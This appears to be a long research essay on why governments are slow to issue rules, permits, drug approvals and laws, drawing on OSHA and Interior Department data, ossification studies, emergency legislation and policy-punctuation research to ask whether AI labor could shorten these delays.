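Creating a new jurisdiction moves the activity to a place where different people decide. This can be legitimate if the host country agrees and the volunteers know what they are consenting to, but the host's consent isn't enough if others bear the risk. Moving the activity also removes only part of the delay, because regulators at home could refuse to rely on the foreign trial.

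Another of Amodei's examples shows that avoiding one human constraint can lead to another. He mentions wiping out disease-carrying mosquitoes with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a wild population. This would take one or a few central actions, whereas a treatment campaign has to reach millions of people one at a time. But people couldn't individually refuse a gene drive as they can a pill, so the whole country, and perhaps its neighbors, would have to decide together. Amodei observes that individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, while the technologies that stay stuck tend to require collective political decisions. This suggests that a gene drive might take years less than a treatment campaign, but that political delays would offset some of the time saved.

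A reasonable test of a faster decision's legitimacy is whether the people whose agreement the law requires can still refuse. If the decision is faster because AI gave them less to object to, it is as legitimate as a slow one. But if an agency uses AI to write a convincing case for skipping public comment because of an emergency that doesn't exist, it has removed the public's chance to object, and people who lose out have good reason not to accept the result.

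### Governments adopt AI late

AI can speed up officials' work only if they are allowed to use it and know how. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind companies in adopting AI. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and the difference was growing. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, but Vaintrob thought the government was still behind.

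A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up, but a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it and clear bottlenecks remained. This broadly fits Vaintrob's argument, though it doesn't show whether companies had pulled further ahead in the meantime.

Vaintrob argues that governments adopt AI more slowly than companies because agencies lack technical staff, their computer systems are old, much of their data is sensitive or not digitized, and buying software is complicated. Officials also have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it fails. She expects the gap to widen, because companies must adapt or go out of business, and those that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better. If AI also improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that is always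 two years behind falls further behind in capability every year.

This delay comes from both kinds of shortage. Hiring engineers and updating databases take labor, which AI could partly supply. A LessWrong comment on *The AI Adoption Gap* adds that much of the delay comes from several levels of approval, procurement and training existing staff. AI could draft the procurement documents, but an agency that needs those documents to buy AI probably doesn't have it yet.

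Leaders who had the tools might still ignore their advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but choose advisers largely by acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. Shulman's AI advisers would have to overcome that habit. Vaintrob acknowledges that poor judgment, polarization and shortsighted incentives also affect how well a government responds, so she treats adoption as necessary but not sufficient.

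She doesn't want agencies simply to adopt AI as fast as they can. An agency that holds back now may rush to adopt AI during a crisis, when it has less time to test the systems and may have fewer suppliers to choose from. Her remedies include simpler procurement, better pay for technical staff and emergency teams of outside experts the government could borrow. The LessWrong commenter objects that an agency would also have to adopt whatever those experts had prepared, which might take as long as building its own tools.

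The adoption gap also makes the wider dispute harder to settle. If government hasn't become noticeably faster since AI systems became able to draft and analyze, thinking may never have been the limit, or it may be that few of the people who handle rules and permits have used the best systems for their main work. Evidence from before AI avoids this problem, because agencies have gained and lost human staff many times.

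### Four questions

The views about what slows government down part ways on four questions that evidence could help answer.

Adding skilled staff should shorten decisions almost everywhere if thinking is scarce, but if agreement is scarce, it should help with routine files that nobody opposes and do little for contested ones. Whether extra staff shorten decisions separates the two views less than one might expect, because nearly everyone accepts that a busy office will clear its queue sooner with more reviewers.

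If an agency that spent four years on a rule can finish a similar one in four weeks with the same staff when every leader wants it, a lack of staff was probably not the main cause of the delay. But in an emergency, leaders often take people off other work, spend more money and waive procedures, so extra labor or fewer mandated waits can also account for the speed. The comparison is most informative when the leaders' agreement is the only thing that changed.

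Shulman's case depends on better analysis or mediation being able to create agreement, but Fukuyama's water example suggests that they usually can't. Some think that giving the public a fair say takes time. On that view, officials' AI may quickly work out an agreement on the public's behalf that the people who lose out still don't accept.

Faster steps may not shorten the whole process if opponents also have AI. A lobby can use the same tools to write longer objections and file more lawsuits. If companies adopt AI before the agencies that regulate them do, objections will increase first, and some decisions could take longer than they do today until the agencies catch up.

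None of these writers has set out predictions in this form, so the table infers them from their arguments.

| Question | Thinking is scarce | Agreement is scarce | Some delay is needed | It depends on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does adding skilled staff shorten decisions? | Yes, almost everywhere | Only where few people object | Yes, down to a minimum time | Yes, for work stuck in queues |
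| Do the same staff act fast once leaders agree? | No, there are still too few of them | Yes | Yes, but losers may resist afterward | Yes, unless treaties, training or construction take time |
| Can better analysis or mediation create agreement? | Often | Rarely | Only if those affected take part | Sometimes |
| Do faster steps shorten the whole process when opponents also have AI? | Yes, because voters can see who is obstructing | Very little | Not below the minimum time | Only if agencies adopt AI as quickly as their opponents |

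The view that AI speeds up some parts of government and leaves others slow is the easiest to agree with and the hardest to test, because almost any result can fit it. It becomes testable where its supporters say in advance which things will stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse name treaties, training and terms of office. Amodei names collective political decisions, and Vaintrob names agencies that adopt AI late. The view would be wrong about treaties if rival powers with AI negotiators started to conclude them in weeks, and wrong about late adopters if permit offices that used AI heavily were no faster than those that didn't.

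## What delays rules, permits and drug approvals

Records from before AI can partly show whether extra skilled staff shorten decisions. Agencies publish the dates when they propose and finish a rule, so researchers can measure elapsed time fairly well. But the dates don't show whether anyone was working on the rule in between, whether it was waiting in a queue, or whether someone was refusing to agree to it. Researchers have to infer that from other evidence, such as how many people an agency assigned or how friendly Congress was at the time.

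### Eight years for a workplace safety standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes the safety standards that US employers must follow. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined why these standards take so long to issue. The report covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from OSHA's first public sign that it was working on the subject to the final version. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years.

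On average, 54 of those 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal for public comment, and 39 came after. The waits that the law imposes are a small part of the total. The two 60-day periods that a major rule now goes through would account for about four months.

When GAO asked officials and outside experts about the causes of delay, they most often named the procedural requirements that Congress and presidents have added since 1980, changes in the agency's priorities, and the demanding test that courts apply to OSHA's standards. Most of the procedural requirements make OSHA do work rather than wait. OSHA has to assess each standard's costs and benefits and show that it is technologically and economically feasible, which courts have held it must do industry by industry. If a standard would significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA must convene a panel of their representatives,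 which officials said adds about eight months. Since a Supreme Court decision on benzene in 1980, it must also show that workers face a significant risk, which for health hazards generally means a quantitative risk assessment.

Much of this is analysis and drafting, which AI might do. But some of it depends on facts that nobody has collected yet. OSHA's staff and contractors visit worksites to learn how firms use a chemical and what controlling it would cost, but generally only where the employer lets them in. Sometimes no source lists the uses of a chemical. Writing an industry survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes OSHA at least a year.

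OSHA's ergonomics rule, which dealt with injuries to muscles and joints, is the closest thing to a test of whether extra staff speeds up rulemaking. The agency worked on the rule for much of the 1990s without publishing a proposal. After interest in the rule grew, OSHA published a proposal in November 1999 and the final rule a year later, compared with an average of 39 months for that stage. Officials told GAO that nearly 50 full-time staff from the standards office worked on it, along with half the staff economists and seven or eight lawyers. A new standard usually gets five people in total.

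With roughly ten times the usual staff, the final stage therefore went a little over three times as fast. If ten times the staff does the labor-dependent work ten times as fast, Amdahl's formula implies that about three quarters of the usual 39 months depended on labor. One case can't support a precise figure, and the agency's leaders also wanted this rule badly, which may have sped it up regardless of staff. The extra staff came from work on other standards, which had been priorities and now had to wait. OSHA finished the rule, but it lacked the political support to last, and Congress voided it by a joint resolution.

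Standards with deadlines were also finished faster. Congress or the courts set time frames for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress had excused at least three of the nine from certain procedures, such as public comment on the proposal. Congress may also set deadlines mainly for standards that already have broad support.

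A rule's difficulty seems to delay it less than one would expect. Several experts told GAO that health standards, which deal with hazards like asbestos, are harder to issue than safety standards, which deal with hazards like falls. Yet health standards took about six years and four months on average, while safety standards took eight and a half years. GAO thought deadlines might explain part of the difference, because six of the 23 health standards had them, compared with three of the 35 safety standards.

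The standards OSHA finished in the 1980s took 70 months on average, compared with 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so delays did not grow steadily as procedural requirements accumulated. This is weak evidence that the requirements don't slow OSHA down, because only ten standards date from the 2000s and the averages leave out unfinished ones. OSHA began work on a silica standard in 1997, for example, and had not issued it when GAO reported in 2012.

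Nobody knows why some standards took so long. OSHA started work on three construction standards in July 1977, covering scaffolds, fall protection, and stairways and ladders. It proposed all three on the same day in November 1986 and finished them in 1990, 1994 and 1996. The finish dates could be staggered because the same few people worked on one standard after another, but disputes of different lengths would produce the same pattern. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* quotes GAO's Revae Moran as saying of such cases, "That's not documented anywhere". EHS Today's *GAO Chief* likewise quotes GAO's witness as saying that in some cases the auditors couldn't tell why OSHA took so long. The causes of delay that GAO lists are therefore what informed people believe, and its averages don't show how many months each cause added.

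### Whether procedure slows rules down

Legal scholars who write about "ossification" argue that since the mid-1970s courts, presidents and Congress have demanded so much justification for each rule that agencies can no longer issue rules in a reasonable time. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against the records of the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife. They collected 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990 and compared proposals made through 1975 with later ones.

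The department became slower at finishing rules. In the earlier period, it finished about 80 percent of its proposed rules within 200 days and about 90 percent within a year. In the later period, it finished about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it needed roughly two years to reach 90 percent. But it issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period, and it finished nearly 88 percent of what it proposed, compared with nearly 89 percent earlier. Only 17 rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was mixed and relatively weak.

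Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, disagreed in a reply, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. He proposed judging agencies by whether they meet the deadlines Congress sets in statutes, which they rarely do. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as too slow. Both can accept that a typical Interior Department rule took longer after 1975.

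The contrast with OSHA arises partly because Yackee and Yackee timed each rule from its proposal, as did the scholars they were answering. They acknowledged that agencies also work on rules before proposing them. Measured from proposal, OSHA's average would be 39 months instead of 93. That is still much slower than Interior, whose rules include matters like signs in a park. Yackee and Yackee also left withdrawn proposals out of their timings, and some of those may have been stuck for years.

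The reason Interior slowed down is less clear. The Endangered Species Act, which took effect at the end of 1973, gave the department's Fish and Wildlife Service a new kind of decision. From 1974 to 1990, the service finished just under 60 percent of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with virtually all its other rules. Yackee and Yackee suggested that endangered species rules may depend on complex scientific evidence or be highly charged politically. Some of the slowdown therefore came from harder subjects and might have happened under the old procedures too.

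Agencies also wrote far more. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words before 1976 to 4,014 words afterward. A 1959 rule on two national parks had one sentence about public comments, and readers couldn't tell from it whether there had been any. A 1986 rule on structures and signs in Lafayette Park, across from the White House, came with nearly 6,000 words summarizing and answering comments and another 6,000 on its history and justification. AI can easily draft documents this long. But a person can write 4,000 words in a week or two, so longer documents explain months of extra delay only if the people who write and check them have other work waiting.

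Other studies agree with the Interior data but don't settle the cause. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, an earlier paper covering every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006, the same two researchers found that procedural constraints might even speed up rules, although the effect seemed to fade or reverse as a proposal aged. Yackee and Yackee (2025), *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, used a survey of 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states and found evidence that state agencies, too, issue numerous rules. Bill Jordan studied 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies and found that judicial review did not significantly hinder the agencies in pursuing their goals, according to a review of this literature on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

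Procedure can still cripple particular rules, as it may have done at OSHA. Yackee and Yackee acknowledged this, but argued that scholars had generalized from famous failures to thousands of ordinary rules. Those failures may nevertheless be the more relevant cases for how fast government can act during rapid technological change. A government that suddenly has to regulate a powerful new technology will be writing rules with high stakes and organized opponents, which are more like OSHA's standards than rules about park signs.

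### Passing a draft from office to office

If procedure mostly creates work, the time needed to finish a rule depends on how an agency organizes that work. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Organizing Agencies to Promulgate Rules* (2018) describes two common arrangements. In a hierarchical agency, the office that knows the subject writes the whole draft, then sends it to the lawyers, economists and senior officials for approval. In a team-based agency, such as the Federal Highway Administration, people from several of these offices write it together. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) falls between the two, because one office writes the draft but consults the others along the way.

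The hierarchical method requires fewer people to meet. But a lawyer who first sees a draft when it is finished may find a flaw that forces a rewrite, and the new version may then have to go through the other offices again. Each pass also puts the draft into another queue.

Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, studied over 200 economically significant rules that agencies proposed from 2007 to 2010. They used the job titles of the contacts listed for each rule to work out how many types of staff were closely involved. Each additional type was associated with a reduction of more than 30 percent in the number of days the rule took.

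Carrigan and Mills measured the variety of staff, so their result doesn't show what happens when an agency hires more people. They also did not assign agencies to one method or the other, and a rule that leaders care about may attract both a broader team and faster approvals. They measured time from when a proposed rule reached the White House for review. Team-based drafting takes more time at the outset, mostly before that point, so the total saving could be smaller than 30 percent.

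Courts were also more than seven percentage points more likely to set aside some part of a rule when it took one standard deviation less time. The fastest of OSHA's 58 standards, for example, was finished in 15 months and set exposure limits for over 400 air contaminants at once. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck it down because OSHA had not adequately shown that each substance posed a significant risk. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again.

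Delays blamed on politics can also come from poor organization. In 2015 and 2016 the federal agency for pipeline safety faced criticism for not finishing tougher rules after a series of fatal explosions. According to Carrigan and Mills, the media focused on efforts by oil and gas companies to slow the process. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency also had no established process for defining what its program offices, lawyers and safety chief were each supposed to do. The companies may well have caused delay, but the agency would probably have been slow without them.

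Some queues are outside the agency, and the most important is at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, OIRA reviews significant draft rules from all but the independent regulatory agencies, once before the proposal and once before the final version, and helps ensure that they reflect the president's policies. In case studies, GAO found that OIRA's review led to changes in 10 of 12 rules, and about half of those involved the text of the regulation.

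Researchers disagree about whether White House review delays rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, which found hardly any link between the review and how long a rule took. According to the essay, delays that seem to come from the review might instead come from uncertainty about policy or an argument inside the agency. A case study of a single rule can't separate these causes.

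OIRA's review is a political check, but Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) argued in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* that the office's behavior depends on its capacity as well as on political motives. If so, even a rule that the president favors may not pass quickly. They tested their argument on more than 22,000 regulations that OIRA reviewed. President Obama's jobs council observed in 2011 that the office had shrunk by half and recommended more staff, according to a commentary from the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University.

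OIRA resembles the single official in the queueing model, since many agencies send their rules to one small office. If its staff shrinks while the number of rules stays the same, the wait grows much faster than the staff falls. This fits Shulman's second mechanism, in which a leader who already knows what he wants lacks enough trusted people to carry it out. More cognitive labor would help here, even though the review has a political purpose. It would not help when OIRA holds a rule because the White House dislikes it. A log of arrival and departure dates doesn't show which of these reasons caused a delay.

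### Agencies that wait for friendlier politics

An agency may also slow down on purpose. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Rachel Potter summarizes her study of more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. The president, Congress and the courts can each overturn a rule or punish the agency that wrote it, so, she argues, agencies rush to finish rules when the political climate is favorable and stall when it isn't, hoping it will improve.

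Her data fit this. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency. The complexity of the rules, which might slow them by giving officials more work, did not account for the pattern. But hostile politicians can also cut an agency's budget or leave its senior posts empty, so officials who seem to be waiting for a friendlier political climate may instead be short of staff.

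Potter's finding is the best evidence here that some of the idle months in a rule's history are spent waiting for agreement. Officials expect a refusal, so they hold the rule back before anyone has refused it. More analysts would not end this delay, and better political forecasting might even help an agency choose its moment and wait longer. The same agencies move quickly when the political climate turns favorable, which suggests they already had enough staff for those rules, unless they pull people off other work, as OSHA did for its ergonomics rule.

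Changes of leadership also delay standards. Officials told GAO that the political appointee who runs OSHA typically stays for about three years and that each new one tends to change the agency's priorities. A standard takes nearly eight years on average, so work on it has to continue through two or three changes of leader. A standard that falls out of favor has to wait for another leader who wants it, and by then its data may be out of date. If AI cut the work to a year, more standards could start and finish under the same leader. That would save more calendar time than the cut in working time alone, and the 48-month rule calculation leaves out this extra saving.

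### How safeguards turn into steps

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, describes how delay can arise without anyone intending it, through what she calls a "cascade of rigidity". Lawmakers write a safeguard that leaves room for judgment. Each department, agency and office below them then turns it into its own, more specific guidance, and officials at each level find it safer to demand too much than too little. By the time the safeguard reaches the people who do the work, it has become a list of steps they must complete whether or not the steps make sense.

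Pahlka's main example is a law on the security of federal computer systems. It offers about 300 security measures, called controls, and a team is supposed to choose the ones its software needs. According to Pahlka, teams routinely have to implement all 300, which adds months and sometimes years. Several layers of managers must sign before the software can launch, and most of them lack the technical knowledge to judge which controls matter. If something goes wrong, a manager who approved a shorter list will have to explain why. Any one manager can restore the full list by objecting to a shorter one. Pahlka says the checklist also makes software less secure because it takes time away from testing.

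Hiring works similarly. In 2017 a Pentagon technology team held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. His résumé listed the programming tools he had used, but the human resources officer who screened it did not see how they matched the job description and rejected him. When the team intervened, the department advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. It hired him only after increasingly senior officials stepped in. Pahlka points out that the law allows experts to assess candidates in their own field, though many federal employees believe it forbids this.

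The law does not require all 300 controls, but an official who insists on them can cite it, so delays like these are easily mistaken for legal requirements. AI might do much of the work the extra controls create, but that work exists because several people in the hierarchy won't approve anything less. The delay is closer to waiting for agreement, and the people involved are protecting themselves from blame. A trusted AI adviser could tell them what the law says. Whether they would then sign depends on whether their superiors would defend them if something went wrong.

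Pahlka chooses vivid cases and doesn't estimate how common they are. Some of the experts whom GAO interviewed about OSHA similarly thought that defeats in court had taught the agency to try to make its standards invulnerable, but agency officials denied this. Pahlka also misapplies a GAO estimate when she warns that consulting the public about a government use of AI could take four years or more. GAO found that rulemaking took about four years on average, in a study of 16 rules that ranged from about one year to nearly 14. That average covers the whole rulemaking, and the public comment period usually lasts only weeks or months.

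She would give officials more discretion and hire more people who understand the technology. She thinks lawyers, compliance officers and oversight bodies far outnumber the people who can build anything. In her view, government is short of skilled labor, and much of the labor it has goes into satisfying people who can say no. Adding staff or AI would relieve the shortage. But if the overseers also got more capacity, they could check more, and the number of steps might grow.

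### Permits and drug approvals

Unlike a rule, a permit has an applicant who wants a decision. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve it, which can take years. A review might be late for several reasons, each with a different remedy. If an agency has a backlog because of a small budget or high staff turnover, more reviewers would shorten it. If the applicant has not sent its data, more reviewers would not help. A project may also need approval under another law, such as one protecting a rare species. If that approval takes three years, cutting the environmental review from two years to one would not let the project start sooner.

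In 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that set deadlines of days or weeks for environmental reviews of certain energy and mining projects. Such procedures move a file to the front of the queue, shorten the mandated waits and make clear that the department's leaders want a quick decision. A review that meets such a deadline shows that the agency didn't strictly need the usual timetable, but not which of these changes sped it up.

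A two-week review has no room for a 30-day comment period or a field survey of a plant that flowers in one season. Reviewers can use earlier studies of the same site where these exist, and AI could help them read everything on file in an afternoon, but they would still lack any information that nobody has recorded yet. Neighbors who hear of a project after its approval may be able to object only in court.

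An emergency procedure saves no time if a court cancels the resulting decision. OSHA, for example, can issue a temporary standard at once, without its usual process, if workers face grave danger and need the standard for protection. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them, at least in part. OSHA estimated that six months under its 1983 asbestos standard could prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court that reviewed the standard found the estimate too uncertain and thought the analysis should have had public scrutiny first. OSHA also has to replace a temporary standard with a permanent one within six months, which its officials consider difficult. As of 2012, it had issued no temporary standards since 1983.

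The agency that regulates mines has been more successful. It issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody had challenged them in court by then. It oversees a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces a more lenient test if someone sues. Fast decisions may therefore hold up better where officials already know the facts when an emergency begins. An agency can build that knowledge beforehand, but it needs people who visit the mines.

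Of the three, drug approvals are the most like a simple queue, because once a company has finished its clinical trials, the FDA has to decide, and a free reviewer could start right away. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. Reviews became faster in the following years, but this doesn't prove that the FDA had lacked labor, because the fees came with deadlines for its decisions.

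A deadline without new staff speeds up the files it covers by making others wait longer, while new staff can shorten the wait for everyone. In the queueing model, if an office that is busy 90 percent of the time gains a quarter more capacity, it is busy 72 percent of the time and the average wait falls by more than three quarters. Checking whether FDA work that had no deadline got slower after 1992 could help tell the two effects apart. If it did not, the new reviewers probably account for much of the speedup. Comparing total review times before and after the law can't separate the two effects.

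Even an instant review would leave most of a drug's path to market unchanged, because the trials come first and more staff at the regulator would not make patients' results arrive sooner.

### Sorting the delays

Several of these causes involve more than one kind of time. The table lists each under the kind that it seems to affect most.

| Kind of time | Examples | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
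| Working time | Feasibility studies, risk assessments, answers to comments | Faster analysis, except where someone has to visit a site |
| Queueing time | Standards that waited while OSHA's staff wrote the ergonomics rule, drafts that pass from office to office, rules at an understaffed White House office, drug applications | More staff, or teams that include every office from the start |
| Mandated waiting | Comment periods, the delay before a rule takes effect | A change in the law |
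| Waiting for agreement | Rules that agencies hold back from hostile politicians, managers who won't sign a shorter list of controls | A change in who governs or in who takes the blame |

OSHA's figures give a rough idea of the size of these categories at one agency. The mandated waits take about four of the 93 months. Standards with a deadline took about 45 months less than the others. A deadline does not add analysts, and Congress waived steps for only some of these standards, so much of the 45 months was probably time when no one was working on the standards without deadlines. Either the staff were busy with other work, which more labor would fix, or the leaders did not want the standard finished, which more labor would not change.

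To separate delays caused by a shortage of labor from those caused by leaders' decisions, an auditor would have to find out what the standards office's staff were doing each time a file sat idle. If they were working on a standard that their leaders ranked higher, the file was waiting for both labor and a decision. The leaders chose which standard to postpone, but they had to choose because they had enough people for only a few. With abundant labor, a low-ranked standard could go ahead along with the favored ones, while one that the leaders oppose would still be held up.

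## What delays laws and crisis decisions

If leaders' decisions account for many of the idle months, the same officials should work much faster when every leader wants the same thing. Emergencies are the closest thing to a test of this, because a crisis can lead governments and their opponents to agree within days.

### How long laws usually take

The European Union publishes the clearest official figures on how long laws take. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, both have to agree to it. In the 2019–2024 term, laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and laws that needed a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). About 86 percent of laws were agreed at first reading (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Adoption of OLP acts*, 2025), so the average for all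 laws was about 20 months.

Negotiators from the three institutions held 973 joint meetings during the term, nearly four a week, so they did a lot of work in those months. But the figures don't show what held up a proposal between meetings, and they leave out proposals that never became law.

For Congress, the best measure is of deadlock rather than time. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), the political scientist Sarah Binder listed the issues that unsigned New York Times editorials raised at least four times during a two-year Congress, then calculated the share that Congress and the president had left unresolved by the end. Counting laws would be misleading, she explained in Good Authority (2023), because a count treats a law on a narrow matter the same as one that funds the whole government. The count in Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) therefore does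 not show how many problems the Congress of 2023–24 left unsolved.

In 2011–12, 71 percent of the major issues ended in deadlock, tying 1999–2000 for the highest share since 1947. Binder thinks this figure is too low, because she counted weak compromises as successes. One was a highway law that ran for two years instead of the traditional six because the parties couldn't agree on how to pay for more.

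In 2009–10, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, the score was nearly thirty points lower. Republicans then won the House. Congress did not lose nearly as large a share of its staff between those two Congresses, so a shortage of labor does not easily explain the change. But the number of major issues also rose, which would make a busy legislature look more deadlocked.

Political scientists disagree about how much party control affects lawmaking. David Mayhew counted landmark laws without comparing them to the number of issues, and found that Congress passed about as many under divided government as under unified government. Binder finds that unified control makes it easier to pass laws, while polarized parties and differences between the House and Senate make it harder. Chiou and Rothenberg repeated an earlier version of her analysis and showed that the way researchers measure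 legislators' preferences affects what seems to cause gridlock. These explanations all concern politicians' preferences and voting rules, but we can't rule out that staff numbers matter too from studies that leave them out.

The attacks of September 11 brought agreement in Congress on the issues they raised, but there is little sign that Congress got much better at resolving other issues. The Congress of 2001–02 left 34 percent of 35 major issues unresolved. Eight of the 35 came directly from the attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. It therefore failed to resolve about 12 of the other 27, or 44 percent, which is close to the share for 2009–10.

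### Laws passed in days

| Law | First public text | Became law | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CARES Act, on pandemic relief | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 days |
| UK Coronavirus Act | March 19, 2020 | March 25, 2020 | 6 days |
| EU regulation on pandemic investment | March 13, 2020 | March 30, 2020 | 17 days |
| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act | April 12, 2025 | April 12, 2025 | Same day |

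The EU passed its pandemic regulation under the same procedure that normally takes 17 months. The CARES Act spent about $2 trillion, and the Senate passed it by 96 votes to none. (Congress technically put its text into a health insurance bill from January 2019, so the official record makes it look 14 months old.)

When a bill becomes law quickly, some of the work may have been done earlier. The Coronavirus Act drew on a flu pandemic bill that British officials had drafted after an exercise in 2016. The steel law let ministers keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running after their Chinese owner, Jingye, stopped buying raw materials. Ministers had been negotiating with the company for months, and in late March it announced that it might close the furnaces. About two weeks later, Parliament returned from its Easter break on a Saturday and passed the law that day.

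Emergencies also bring in extra staff and suspend other work. When Parliament met that Saturday, steel was the only business. So these laws show that legislation can pass faster than the usual timetable, but not how much of the speed came from agreement and how much from extra labor.

The next round of American relief comes closer to separating the two. The House passed a further package on May 15, 2020. The pandemic was still going on, and the members and their staff were the same people who had written the CARES Act. But the parties now disagreed over how much to spend, whether to help state governments, and whether to protect businesses from lawsuits. The president did not sign another large relief law until December 27, more than seven months later. An election was approaching and the first panic had passed, but the loss of agreement was probably the most important change, because the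 subject and the staff stayed the same.

The parties had also disagreed in March, when Democrats twice blocked the CARES Act to get changes, but they settled within days. As in a war of attrition, both sides had more reason to give way when each day of waiting did so much harm.

The hurried laws needed different amounts of repair. The CARES Act's fund for small-business loans ran out within two weeks of opening. Congress repaired the program twice in ten weeks, adding money in April and loosening the terms in June because many firms couldn't use the loans as the law required. In Britain, police confused the Coronavirus Act with separate lockdown rules that ministers made the same week. When prosecutors first reviewed the charges under the act, they found that every one was wrong. The steel law has not needed a comparable correction, but it didn't settle who would own the furnaces or pay for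 new ones. Nobody seems to have counted how often emergency laws need repair compared with ordinary laws, and three cases are too few to establish a rate.

The CARES Act corrected a mistake in an earlier hurried law, the tax law of 2017, which Congress wrote in about seven weeks. That law accidentally left renovations of shops and restaurants out of a tax break meant to cover them. Both parties knew about the mistake, and fixing it needed only a short text. But Democrats had voted against the law and had little reason to help correct it in a separate bill. The correction took more than two years because it had to wait for a bill that both parties wanted to pass.

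### Attention or friction

A problem can go unsolved for years because nobody in authority is paying attention to it, or because those who are paying attention can't get others to agree. More cognitive labor would help more with inattention than with disagreement. In *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) tried to separate these two causes.

Congress made only two very minor changes to Social Security, the US public pension, between 1939 and 1950. There was no shortage of proposals. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked for reform, major advisory commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. But members' attention varied, and they introduced only 17 bills in 1943, when the war was competing for their time. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77 percent and extended the program to many more people.

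Jones and colleagues distinguish four costs of deciding. Cognitive costs arise when people don't notice that they need to decide, and information costs arise when they look for the facts. Decision costs come from getting others to agree, and transaction costs from carrying out the agreement. The last two, which they combine, make up an institution's friction. If the system had no costs, it would respond directly to new information:

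*R* = β*S*

Here *S* is the information, β is the benefit from acting on it, and *R* is the change in policy. With a fixed cost *C*, the response becomes

*R* = β*S* − *C*

and the institution does nothing until the benefit covers the cost. Small problems bring no response, while pressure that has built up for years can bring a large one.

They couldn't observe attention and friction separately, so they compared institutions. They assumed the limits of attention are about the same everywhere, because people staff every institution. If that's true, any difference between institutions must come from friction. A stock trader needs nobody's permission to act on news, while a law needs both chambers of Congress and the president.

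They compared the pattern of changes using a statistic called kurtosis, which shows how far a series consists of very small changes and a few very large ones:

kurtosis = average of (*x* − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (*x* − mean)²]²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. For a budget that stays the same in most years, the kurtosis of its yearly changes is higher when jumps are rarer. If the budget rises by 10 percent in one year out of 100, falls by 10 percent in another and otherwise stays the same, the kurtosis is 50. If it rises by 10 percent in five years and falls by 10 percent in five others, the kurtosis is 10.

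Researchers used about 305,000 observations to measure kurtosis, which is higher when mostly small changes are mixed with a few very large ones. The average was 6.37 for elections, the stock market and news coverage, 22.84 for stages of policymaking such as hearings and statutes, and 72.42 for budgets. All were above 3, the value for a normal distribution, so change is uneven even where nobody has to obtain agreement. The researchers attribute this unevenness mostly to limited attention. The much higher values for policymaking fit the idea that friction adds to it.

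Some results didn't fit the order Jones and colleagues expected. Hearings had a higher kurtosis than statutes, although holding a hearing takes much less agreement than passing a law. Executive orders scored 9.75, far below statutes at 23.81. Jones and colleagues had expected the two to be closer, but a president can issue an order without Congress, so executive orders should score low if agreement matters most. Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values. When they compared the shapes of the distributions directly, statutes showed larger jumps than hearings, as predicted. Budgets are the hardest case to interpret because both officials' habits and the need for agreement keep them stable.

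Baumgartner (2009) found the same general pattern in several countries, with higher kurtosis in institutions where decisions are harder to make. But jumps may also happen because people copy each other until a small change becomes a large one, as in a fad. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, object that earlier studies did not separate such copying from friction. Workman and Thomas (2024) note a continuing debate over whether the usual measure captures what the theory describes.

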